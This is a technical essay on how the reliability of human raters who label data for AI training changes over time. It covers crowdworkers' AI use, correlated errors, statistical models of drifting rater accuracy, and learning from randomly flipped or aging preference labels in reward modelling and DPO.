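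*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a five-minute survey about drones run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With so few participants, the true figure for Prolific could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar share, about 9% of 928 Prolific participants, between May and July 2025.

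Everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so a high rating did not screen out AI use. A developer who moved work from Prolific to Mechanical Turk could change the pool drastically while keeping the same entry requirement. Estimates of AI use on Mechanical Turk rose from 33–46% to 83.7%, but this is not a measured trend because the tasks and detection methods differed.

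People may also use AI for some tasks and not others. In a survey of around 800 Prolific users, described in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work. That could be true even if only 8% or 9% did so in any one study.

It is unclear whether AI use makes answers better or worse. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of flagged participants passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of unflagged participants. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the unflagged ones came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect the platforms. In the study of 928 people, flagged participants did better than the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

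None of these studies measured AI use among raters who compare a chatbot's answers. Such raters may have contracts and supervisors, which could make AI use rarer. It would also be harder to detect, because a rater who asks a language model which answer is better just clicks on the model's choice and leaves no pasted text.

### More agreement, less accuracy

Developers often have no answer key, so they rely on agreement between raters as a sign of quality. This works reasonably well when raters make mistakes independently, but raters who consult the same AI system make the same mistakes.

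In a hypothetical example, raters answer questions with two options. Each rater working alone is right 85% of the time, and an AI system is right 75% of the time. On a share s of items, chosen at random, a rater copies the AI's answer. The rater's accuracy is then 0.75s + 0.85(1 − s). Two raters always agree when both copy, which happens on s² of the items. They agree 67.5% of the time when only one copies and 74.5% when neither does.

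| Share of items copied | Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 75% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| 80% | 77% | 89% | 76% |
| 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |

Agreement rises steadily as accuracy falls. The majority vote loses the most accuracy, because voting corrects only the errors that raters don't share. Five raters are far better than one when there is no copying, but the other four add nothing when copying is constant. A more accurate AI system could make each rater better, but the raters' agreement would still make the labels look like more independent evidence than they are.

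*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this convergence on a subjective task, in which groups of five people tagged quotations from community discussions by theme. Without suggestions, all five raters agreed with GPT-4 on only 8% of its tags. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, they agreed on 38%. One tag, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 uses to 19 when raters saw the suggestions as text.

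GPT-4 also scored higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text (F1 of 0.79) than against labels from people who had worked alone (0.47), even though its tags were the same in both comparisons. The themes had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show that accuracy fell. But a developer who saw only the higher score would have badly overestimated how closely the model matched unaided people.

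Raters can converge without AI too. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay raters over five periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. Such drift tends to raise agreement whether or not the mean is right. If all raters drift together, researchers can't detect it from the labels alone, since a change in the items could produce the same data.

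### Disagreement and changing values

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the instructions don't say how long an answer should be, one rater may prefer a brief answer and another a thorough one. Suppose 70% of veteran raters prefer the brief answer and 40% of newcomers do. A pool with 60% veterans prefers the brief answer by 58% to 42%, but a pool with 20% veterans prefers the thorough one by 54% to 46%. The majority has reversed although no one has changed their mind. Retraining the newcomers to agree with the veterans would only hide the difference. The developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow, and then recruit or weight raters accordingly.

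People's values can also change. Users who once wanted an assistant to ask before every step might, after a year, want it to ask only about important ones. Their new labels would contradict their old ones, just as a tired rater's might. Including questions with checkable answers helps to distinguish changed values from carelessness, because a careless rater should also do worse on those questions. Another check is to ask raters to slowly review items where they contradicted themselves. A rater who made a slip will usually return to the earlier label, while one whose values have changed will keep the new label and can explain why.

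If newly recruited raters from the same population also choose the new label, a change in values is even more likely. If values did change, the old labels were correct when people gave them, and a model trained on both old and new labels would learn an average of the two preferences, which may not be what anyone wants now.

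## Statistical models of a judge whose accuracy changes

A developer who has raters' labels but no answer key can estimate how accurate each rater is. The classic method treats each rater's accuracy as constant. Later models let it vary with time, attention, the item or an AI system's suggestion, and each suits some kinds of decline better than others.

### Accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make errors in patient records when the true answer may be unavailable. Its model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each correct label. For a reviewer who can only reject or approve, the table holds the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and their complements. The model keeps this table fixed from the first item to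 the last.

The developer knows neither the correct labels nor the confusion matrices, but either one would reveal a lot about the other. Expectation–maximisation (EM) therefore alternates between them:

1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses to estimate that rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
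4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software implementation of the model, calls step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step. To illustrate step 3, suppose that half of all items are faulty, one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater calls an item faulty and the other two call it sound. The odds that it is faulty are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the model treats the item as probably faulty even though most raters called it sound. The next time step 2 runs, the item counts as 80% faulty and 20% sound.

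A little algebra shows why agreement contains enough information. Take two labels, and suppose each rater is right with the same probability a whichever label is correct. Let s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

2 × agreement − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

Three raters give three such products, and s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃)/(s₂s₃). If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then s₁² is 0.64, s₁ is 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for the second rater and 70% for the third. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, because s₁ could also be −0.8. The developer therefore has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

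Both the algebra and EM also assume conditional independence, which means that among items with the same correct label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Raters who copy the same AI system break this assumption. In the earlier example where they copied it on 80% of items, any two of them agreed 89% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 94%, but their real accuracy was 77%.

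Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to fit the model. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, EM often estimates probabilities as exactly 0 or 1, including in their 1979 paper. A rater estimated never to reject a sound item can then outvote everyone else with a single rejection. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, avoid this by adding prior counts to every cell of the matrix.

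On 963 images that 1,705 volunteers had checked for exploding stars, the fixed model had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for a simple majority vote. It is therefore a strong baseline, although in this test it also learned from the true answers for four fifths of the images.

### A fixed rater who compares two answers

For raters who choose between two answers, the baseline is a Bradley–Terry rater with a constant precision β:

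P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

A rater with β = 1 flips 27% of labels when the rewards differ by 1 and 5% when they differ by 3. If β falls to 0.5, the flip rates rise to 38% and 18%. At β = 0 the rater is guessing, so both rates are 50%. The weight on the KL penalty in RLHF is also written β, but it is unrelated.

A rater with lower precision still gets almost every comparison right when the gap in reward is large enough. Lapses of attention cause errors even on obvious comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which amounts to a fixed rate of such lapses.

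### Accuracy that drifts with time

The simplest way to let accuracy change is to give each rater a hidden score x_t, the log-odds of a correct label at step t, and let it wander:

P(correct at step t) = σ(x_t), with x_t = x_{t−1} + ε_t.

Here ε_t is a small random step. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.1, the score typically moves by about 1 over 100 labels, which could take a rater who starts at 90% accuracy (a score of 2.2) to 77% or 96%. Larger steps make the estimate respond faster to a real decline but also make it more sensitive to noise.

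In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) track each rater's changing accuracy with a particle filter. The filter keeps many weighted guesses at a rater's accuracy, shifts them at each step and gives more weight to those that fit the new labels. The estimates also determine which raters to ask next. The method followed raters' true accuracy well without an answer key, and it predicted labels better than a majority vote of all raters. But majority voting ignores differences between raters, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tracking change.

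Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that the 2010 results came entirely from simulation. Their own model adds two parameters for each worker:

x_t = c + φx_{t−1} + ε_t.

When φ is between −1 and 1, the score tends towards c/(1 − φ) instead of wandering without limit. A worker who starts at 90% accuracy with c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9 falls to about 80% after ten labels and levels off at 73%. Jung and colleagues interpret a negative c as a sign that work is getting worse, but this worker declines with a positive c. A negative φ describes someone who alternates between right and wrong answers.

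The researchers tested the model on 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, with an average of 163 labels each. They used each worker's first ten labels to set that worker's parameters, and the model then predicted the later ones one at a time. The comparison method used the worker's average accuracy so far. After the researchers set aside predictions close to 50%, the labels produced with the model matched the experts' labels 79% of the time, compared with 71% for the comparison method and 59% for the workers' original labels.

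This is the clearest advantage for a time-varying model on real data, but the baseline was weak. It averaged over a person's whole history, so it reacted more slowly as the history grew. A simple average of the last 20 labels might have performed somewhat closer to the model. The model also needs to know which past labels were right.

Wang and colleagues used the NetEase data to compare methods that need no answer key. Fitting Dawid–Skene separately to each set of questions, instead of once to the whole period, raised its accuracy from 94.8% to 95.2%, a smaller gain than the most accurate method's. Fitting it separately to each type of task lowered its accuracy to 94.5%, and one neural-network method did slightly worse when refitted for each set of questions. Each refit has fewer labels to learn from, so the added flexibility helps only if the judges' accuracy varies.

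Wang and colleagues also found that, for two workers with more than 50,000 labels each, accuracy on one set predicted accuracy on the next few, with correlations above 0.3. This supports models in which accuracy changes gradually, but the correlations could also arise if neighbouring sets contained similar questions.

Simpson and colleagues let the whole confusion matrix drift instead of a single accuracy score. The matrix can distinguish a change in an overseer's criterion from a loss of sensitivity. One volunteer, who classified 21,933 candidates, gradually stopped giving the highest score both to real exploding stars and to other objects, which looks like a stricter criterion. Another volunteer's matrix changed suddenly and later returned to roughly what it had been. A random walk with small steps would smooth over such a jump.

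### Attentive and inattentive states

A reviewer who starts approving prompts without reading them changes abruptly, so a model with two hidden states, attentive and inattentive, fits better. An attentive reviewer becomes inattentive before the next item with probability g, and an inattentive one recovers with probability h. In the long run, the reviewer is inattentive for a fraction g/(g + h) of items.

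Suppose an attentive reviewer has a 2% chance of becoming inattentive by the next item (g), and an inattentive reviewer has a 10% chance of becoming attentive again (h). Suppose also that the reviewer is right on 95% of items when attentive and 50% when not. They are inattentive a sixth of the time, and their average accuracy is 87.5%. A model that assumes constant accuracy would fit that average but miss the clustering of errors. After one known error, the chance that the reviewer is inattentive rises from 17% to 67%. After two in a row it is 94%, so that would be a good time to suggest a break.

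*GPM* (2020) uses a hidden variable of this kind to switch raters between reliable and unreliable behaviour, including random, repeated and malicious answers. If g and h are constant, lapses are as common in the fourth hour as in the first once the process has settled, so g must rise with time on the task to describe a vigilance decrement. Setting h to zero describes a rater who stops trying and never resumes.

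Outside events can also shift the hidden state. Yin and Chen (2016), in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, predicted whether workers would do well on word puzzles, image classification and finding typos when some tasks carried a bonus. In one of their models, the bonus enters the autoregressive equation as an extra term:

x_t = c + φx_{t−1} + θb_t + ε_t,

where b_t is 1 if task t carries a bonus and 0 otherwise. Yin and Chen compared seven models, two of them Markov models. Almost all beat both the running average and the autoregressive model of Jung and colleagues, neither of which used information about bonuses. The most consistent was a random forest, a general-purpose prediction method that used recent performance and bonuses but had no theory of attention. A developer who only wants to predict the next error may not need a model of what causes it.

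### Attention estimated from the answers

Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, assume that attention rises as a worker warms up and later falls. They give it the shape of a Poisson distribution over the number of tasks done:

P(correct on task i) ∝ attention on task i ∝ mⁱe^(−m)/i!

The parameter m sets the task at which attention peaks, and the method estimates it for each worker from the labels alone. This model is the only one of these that includes a warm-up, like the one Liao and colleagues found among image labellers. But the curve is much too narrow for long sessions. If attention peaks at task 100, it falls to 1.4% of its peak by task 130 under the formula. The formula also has no term for breaks.

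Tu and colleagues compared their method with a version that ignores attention, using four sets of labels. Modelling attention improved accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers generated the changes in attention themselves, from the same distributions that the model assumes. The test therefore shows that the method can recover such a pattern if it exists, but not that real workers follow one.

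On the original data, the version without attention beat Dawid–Skene by 3 to 10 points. It used the content of the items, assuming that similar items tend to have the same label. In these tests, information about the items helped more than information about attention.

### Errors that depend on the item or on the AI

Some items are harder than others, and a model that ignores this can mistake a difficult week for a tired rater. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, use a model called GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009:

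P(rater i is right on item j) = σ(α_i × e_j).

Here α_i is the rater's ability and e_j, which is always positive, is the item's ease. The Rasch model for exam marks subtracts difficulty instead of multiplying by ease. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, weak raters got every easy item right but only 54% of hard ones. With two easy items for every hard one, such a rater is right 85% of the time. If the proportions are reversed in a later period, accuracy falls to 69%, and fitting Dawid–Skene to each period separately would show a decline even though the rater's ability hasn't changed.

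GLAD assumes that everyone finds the same items hard. In *Modeling annotator expertise*, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010) instead let each person's expertise depend on the item, so one rater can be good at spotting leaked passwords and another at spotting deleted files. Neither model lets a rater's accuracy change over time.

The bonus term suggests a way to include an AI system's advice. Let u be +1 if the suggestion is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none:

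P(correct) = σ(x + θu).

The rater's own skill is x, and θ is how strongly the AI's suggestion influences them. When both are 1.1, the rater is right 75% of the time without a suggestion, 90% with a correct one and 50% with an incorrect one. Deskilling lowers x, and growing automation bias raises θ. If the AI is right 95% of the time and θ rises to 3 with x unchanged, the rater's overall accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, but their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong falls from 50% to 13%.

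Including the suggestion in the model also partly restores conditional independence. Raters who see the same wrong suggestion will tend to make the same mistake, but their remaining errors may be independent once the model accounts for the suggestion. To do this, the developer needs a record of what each rater saw, which doesn't exist for raters who consult a chatbot in private.

### A changing standard or a worsening judge

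All these models treat the correct label as fixed. Over a long deployment, either the standard that labels should meet or the judge's ability to apply it can change. The newest labels are best if the standard changes, as when users no longer want an assistant to ask before every step, but the oldest are best if the judge gets worse.

Suppose raters labelled some items a year ago with 90% accuracy, and when they label them again today, 70% of the new labels match the old ones. Raters whose accuracy has fallen to 75% would produce this result, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. So would raters who are still 90% accurate but follow a new standard that reverses the correct answer on 18.75% of items.

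| | Worsening judge | Changing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new labels match | 70% | 70% |
| Old labels correct by today's standard | 90% | 75% |
| New labels correct by today's standard | 75% | 90% |
| Best weights for an old and a new label | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Two raters agree today | 62.5% | 82% |

Each label is weighted by the log-odds that it is correct, which are 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 1.1 at 75%. Always discarding old labels is therefore the right policy when the standard changes, but when raters tire it throws away their more accurate labels.

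Models of drifting accuracy treat a rater's growing disagreement with the pool as a loss of accuracy. If one rater adopts a new standard before the others, the model therefore lowers its estimate of that rater's accuracy just as their labels become the most useful. Simpson and colleagues found that the group of volunteers whose judgments came closest to what the project's designers intended appeared last. The volunteers may have learned, or the designers may have changed the interface or instructions.

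The last row of the table offers a way to tell the cases apart, because raters who have become less accurate also agree less with each other. This test works only if the raters' errors are independent and all of them have adopted the new standard, since they will also disagree while only some have adopted it.

### What labels alone cannot show

If all raters drift together, no analysis of their labels can separate worse judging from harder items. This follows from GLAD's equation. If every rater's ability α halves between March and June while the items stay as easy as before, each rater's chance of being right on an item of ease e becomes σ(½ × α × e). The chance is the same if the raters keep their ability but the June items have half the ease.

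Given the correct labels, those chances determine the probability of every possible set of answers. The two explanations therefore predict the same data, including the disagreements, so collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish them. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem, because halving every rater's precision β has the same effect as halving every difference in reward.

In this case the labels at least show that accuracy fell. For raters who went from 90% to 75%, agreement drops from 82% to 62.5%, and the earlier algebra recovers both accuracies. If the raters' errors are not independent, the labels may not show even the fall. For example, if all reviewers begin in June to treat commands that upload files to an outside server as harmless, their approvals will look exactly as they would if the agent had stopped producing harmful uploads. EM will estimate the same accuracy as before,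 because it compares each reviewer with the consensus, and the consensus has changed too.

A developer could tell worse judging from harder items by comparing the raters with a single rater known to be steady. A frozen AI model doesn't tire, but using it as the steady rater can mislead, because items can become harder for people without becoming harder for the model. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the people were judging worse.

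### A few known answers

Items with known answers solve the problem more directly, but which items to use depends on the question. Fresh items, drawn from June's work and checked by experts, show how accurate the raters are now, and would reveal the reviewers who approve harmful uploads. They don't show why accuracy fell, because nobody knows how hard the raters would have found them in March. To find out why, the developer has to give the raters some of the March items again, as in the earlier test for rater pools.

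The developer needs only a modest number of answers. Among 100 independent answers to the March items, it should expect about 10 errors if the raters' accuracy is still 90% and about 25 if it has fallen to 75%. If the developer concludes that their accuracy has fallen whenever there are 17 or more errors, it will be wrong about 2% of the time in either case. With 40 answers and a cut-off of 7 errors, it will be wrong about 10% of the time. Detecting smaller declines takes far more answers, and ten raters answering the same ten items provide less information than 100 separate items would.

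Jung and Lease, in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, compared using a small supply of known answers all at the start to train the model with using them at intervals to update it. Spreading them out tended to work better. Known answers from the first week establish a rater's initial accuracy, but estimates of later accuracy still depend on the model's assumptions about drift.

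Items with known answers test only the faults they contain. A set with no harmful uploads would give the June reviewers a perfect score.

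## What can still be learned when errors are random

Labels from raters who have become less reliable are still useful if the errors are random and fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Errors are random when the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the content of the item. The developer needs more of these labels than of accurate ones. How many more depends on the flip rate η (the fraction of labels that are wrong) and, if η changes during the project, on how the developer weights early and late labels.

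### Why learning survives random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a learner who has to pick the correct rule from a list of N, such as rules for telling faulty commands from sound ones. The learner sees labeled examples, but each label is flipped independently with probability η.

With clean labels, the learner could discard any rule that disagreed with a single example. With flipped labels, even the correct rule disagrees with some examples, so the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. A rule that is wrong on a share d of items disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. Its disagreement rate is therefore

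d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at a rate of η. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of items disagrees with them more often, by ε(1 − 2η). Flips narrow this gap, but it reaches zero only when η is one half and the labels carry no information.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so telling two rates apart takes a number of examples proportional to one over the square of the gap. It follows from Angluin and Laird's proof that

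m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of items. For 1,000 rules, an ε of 10% and a δ of 1%, that is about 2,400 examples with no flips, 6,800 with 20% flips and 61,000 with 40%. Random flips multiply the data needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, because the correct rule's disagreement rate is exactly η and the lowest rate on the list is an estimate of it. But Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, even for simple kinds of rule.

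In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues avoided that search by correcting the loss that a learning algorithm minimises. Their method also allows the two labels to have different flip rates, which suits a reviewer's approvals and rejections. The factor 1 − 2η then becomes one minus the sum of the two flip rates, which for a reviewer is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

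The reviewer in the first worked example had a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a difference of 0.70. When the catch rate later fell to 60%, the difference fell to 0.57 if only the criterion had risen, and to 0.36 if only sensitivity had fallen. The number of decisions a developer needs to train a classifier is proportional to the inverse square of this difference. Compared with a perfect reviewer, the developer would need about 2.0 times as many decisions before the decline, 3.1 times as many if the criterion had risen, and 7.7 times as many if sensitivity had fallen. The same drop in catch rate therefore requires far more data when it comes from lost sensitivity than when it comes from a stricter criterion.

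### How many clean labels a tiring rater provides

To extend the result to a changing flip rate, suppose a rater repeatedly compares answers A and B, and A's reward is higher by a small amount Δ. Each label scores +1 if the rater prefers A and −1 if they prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful rater prefers A with probability about ½ + Δ/4, so the average score is about Δ/2. If the label at step t flips at random with probability η_t, the average becomes about (1 − 2η_t)Δ/2, while the variance stays close to 1.

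If the developer gives label t a weight w_t, the natural estimate of Δ is

2 Σ w_t y_t / Σ w_t(1 − 2η_t),

where y_t is the score. Its variance is 4 Σ w_t² / [Σ w_t(1 − 2η_t)]². An estimate from n clean labels would have a variance of 4/n, so the noisy labels are worth

[Σ w_t(1 − 2η_t)]² / Σ w_t²

clean ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when each weight is proportional to 1 − 2η_t, and it then equals Σ(1 − 2η_t)².

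Take 10,000 such comparisons, with a flip rate that rises steadily from 5% to 35%.

| Labels used | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|
| All, weighted by 1 − 2η_t | 3,900 |
| All, weighted equally | 3,600 |
| First 2,000 only | 1,410 |
| Last 2,000 only | 260 |

The best weighting gains only about 8% over equal weighting, so a developer who can't measure η_t precisely loses little by ignoring it here. Keeping only the newest labels is much worse, because it discards more than 90% of the information.

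Every label with a flip rate below one half improves the estimate if the labels are weighted optimally, but with equal weights an extra label helps only if its 1 − 2η_t is more than about half the average so far. In this example, 1 − 2η_t averages 0.6 over all 10,000 labels and is 0.3 for the last one, so the rater reaches that limit just as the batch ends. If the flip rate kept rising, further labels would make an equally weighted estimate worse.

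The formula overstates how much information remains in comparisons with a clear winner. At a flip rate of 20%, a near-even comparison keeps 36% of its information about the difference in reward, but one with a difference of 3 keeps only 9%. A careful rater would choose the worse answer in about 5% of such comparisons, and the size of the difference can be estimated from how often that happens. When random errors also flip 20% of labels, they account for most choices of the worse answer.

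*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) contains the closest general theorem, an error bound for datasets that combine groups of labels with different flip rates, provided the developer knows each rate. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid some penalty for flips, although its lower bound on the data needed grows only as 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the flip rate.

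### What random flips do to a reward model

Randomly flipped labels make a reward model underestimate differences in reward. If a careful rater would prefer A with probability p and each label is flipped with probability η, the labels favour A with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. A reward model that fits these labels learns the log-odds of that probability instead of the log-odds of p.

| Flip rate | True difference of 1 becomes | True difference of 3 becomes | Largest possible difference |
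|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 | No limit |
| 5% | 0.89 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| 35% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

A flip rate below one half never reverses the majority preference between two answers. If it shrank every reward difference by the same factor, it would also do little harm in the last step of RLHF. Halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling the weight on the KL penalty, so the developer could compensate by halving that weight. In practice, large differences shrink more than small ones, so no single adjustment fully compensates.

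Unequal flip rates do more damage. Suppose a rater compares answer A with a reference answer at the start of the project, when the flip rate is 5%, and compares answer B with the same reference at the end, when it is 35%. A's true reward is 1 higher than the reference's, and B's is 2 higher. The reward model learns differences of 0.89 for A and 0.47 for B, so it wrongly ranks A above B, even though every error was random and each comparison still favours the right answer.

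The same thing can happen to whole topics. If raters judge programming answers in the first month and medical answers in the last, the reward model will weight quality about three times as heavily in programming as in medicine. Shuffling the work prevents this. If each pair of answers is equally likely to come up at any point in the project, every pair has the same average flip rate of 20%. The reward model then learns about 0.57 for A and 0.99 for B, which is the right order.

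### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct for it during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as β times the log of the ratio of the new model's probability of producing it to the starting model's, then minimises the loss developers use to fit a reward model.

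Let L be the loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss if the label were reversed. The corrected loss is

[(1 − η)L − ηL′] / (1 − 2η).

Suppose η is 20% and the model scores the better answer 2 points higher. The loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one, and the correction changes these to −0.54 and 2.79. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or about 0.13, the same as with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds for any scores and any η below one half. The same correction works for a separate reward model.

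Chowdhury and colleagues show that their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which matches the classical result. Their analysis assumes a simplified class of language models and answers varied enough to cover what the best model might write.

In one experiment, GPT-2 Large, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, the reviews had an average reward of 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94. By the formula for near-even comparisons, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are worth only 400 clean ones, so the strong result partly reflects an easy task. Pairs with close rewards had also been removed.

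The correction has a weakness when the model is flexible. Ordinary DPO pushes two answers apart less as the model's preference for the answer labelled better grows. The corrected version adds a constant push of η/(1 − 2η), or 0.33 at a 20% flip rate. It applies this push to flipped and correct labels alike, and relies on the correct ones to outweigh the flipped ones. If each pair appears only once, a large model could memorise the flipped labels and keep lowering its training loss. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this kind of memorisation in reward models. The proof by Chowdhury and colleagues prevents the gap between answers from growing without limit by assuming a limit on the size of the parameters.

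The method also assumes a constant flip rate. Suppose the developer uses the average of 20% when the true rate rises from 5% to 35%. A true difference of 1 is then estimated as 1.71 for pairs judged at the start and 0.47 for pairs judged at the end. Uncorrected training gave 0.89 and 0.28, so the correction restores the overall scale but still leaves early differences too large relative to late ones. When the true difference is 3, raters at the start choose the better answer 91% of the time. A 20% flip rate allows at most 80%, so training increases the estimated difference without limit.

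The obvious repair is to use each label's own η_t. Every corrected loss is then right on average, but those from late labels vary much more, because the formula divides them by a smaller number. If the developer adds them with equal weight, the 10,000 labels are worth only 2,700 clean ones, fewer than with no correction at all. Multiplying each corrected loss by (1 − 2η_t)² restores the 3,900. The weighted loss is

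(1 − 2η_t) × [(1 − η_t)L − η_tL′].

Another option is to include the flips in the rater model, so that the predicted chance of preferring A is η_t + (1 − 2η_t)σ(r_A − r_B), and fit the recorded labels directly. Christiano and colleagues did this with a constant flip rate of 5%, by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Chowdhury and colleagues decided against this kind of loss because its average differs from the clean loss. However, with the right η_t and enough data, the true rewards still minimise it, and it automatically gives late labels less influence.

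### Discounting old labels

Most work on preferences that change over time weights labels by age instead of accuracy. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed Non-Stationary DPO for data in which people's preferences drift. It starts from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward depends on the time t as well as the answer:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

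The method aims to train a language model that suits the reward at the current time, T. It multiplies the DPO loss for each label from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, labels from 14 steps before the newest have a weight of about 0.5, and labels from 99 steps before have a weight of about 0.006.

The guarantee requires a limit on how much preferences change. The best parameters for the language model may move gradually or jump, but the total distance they move must stay below a known constant, B_T. There must also be some labels from every time step. For the same simplified class of models as in robust DPO, Son and colleagues then set γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)), where d is the number of parameters. They prove that the expected reward falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to

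d × B_T^½ × n^(−¼),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels. For methods that assume fixed preferences, the usual rate is n^(−½), so four times as many are enough.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using simulated drift. In one test, a reward model labelled the early comparisons, and a second reward model that often disagreed with the first labelled the rest. Across the tests with sudden changes, Non-Stationary DPO predicted the current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignored time. In another test, survey preferences shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with the discount and about 55% without it. In some tests, the researchers set γ using the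 date of the change, which a developer might not know.

These experiments all simulate a changing standard, which makes newer labels more useful, but a tiring rater's newest labels are the worst. If the 10,000 labels from the tiring rater cover 100 time steps, discounting older labels by a factor of 0.95 per step reduces the value of the whole set from that of 3,600 clean labels to that of about 660.

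The drift limit doesn't protect against this mistake. For a tiring rater, the true B_T is zero, so the formula gives γ = 1 and no discount. But if a developer estimated drift from the labels, a reward difference of 1 would appear to shrink from 0.89 to 0.28, as if people had come to care less about it. The method would then discount the accurate labels to match the ones the rater gave when tired.

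Son and colleagues also found that the discount did no harm when preferences stayed the same. That may not make it a safe default, because a reward model supplied the labels in that test, so late labels were as accurate as early ones. The discount reduced the 10,000 labels to the equivalent of about 3,900, which was evidently enough for the task.

*ANML* (2026) shows more clearly when discounting older labels helps. In a small classification test, the researchers made older labels more likely to be out of date, and discounting by age cut the error rate from 14.4% to 12.6%. It gave no benefit on unchanging data, and it made results worse by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points when the measurements of older items had shifted but their labels were still current.

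### Learning while the comparisons are still coming in

So far the labels have been a fixed set. A developer may instead use earlier results to choose which answers to compare next. In the standard model, called duelling bandits, a learner has K options and T rounds. In each round it picks two options and observes which one wins. Its regret for that round is the amount by which the best option's chance of beating each of the two exceeds one half, averaged over the two. Picking the best option twice gives zero regret.

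Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the winning probabilities change between rounds and compared the learner with the best option at each moment. They proved two limits on total regret, again leaving out logarithmic factors:

- √(SKT), where S is the number of stretches during which the probabilities stay fixed
- V^⅓ × K^⅓ × T^⅔, where V adds up the largest change in any winning probability from each round to the next.

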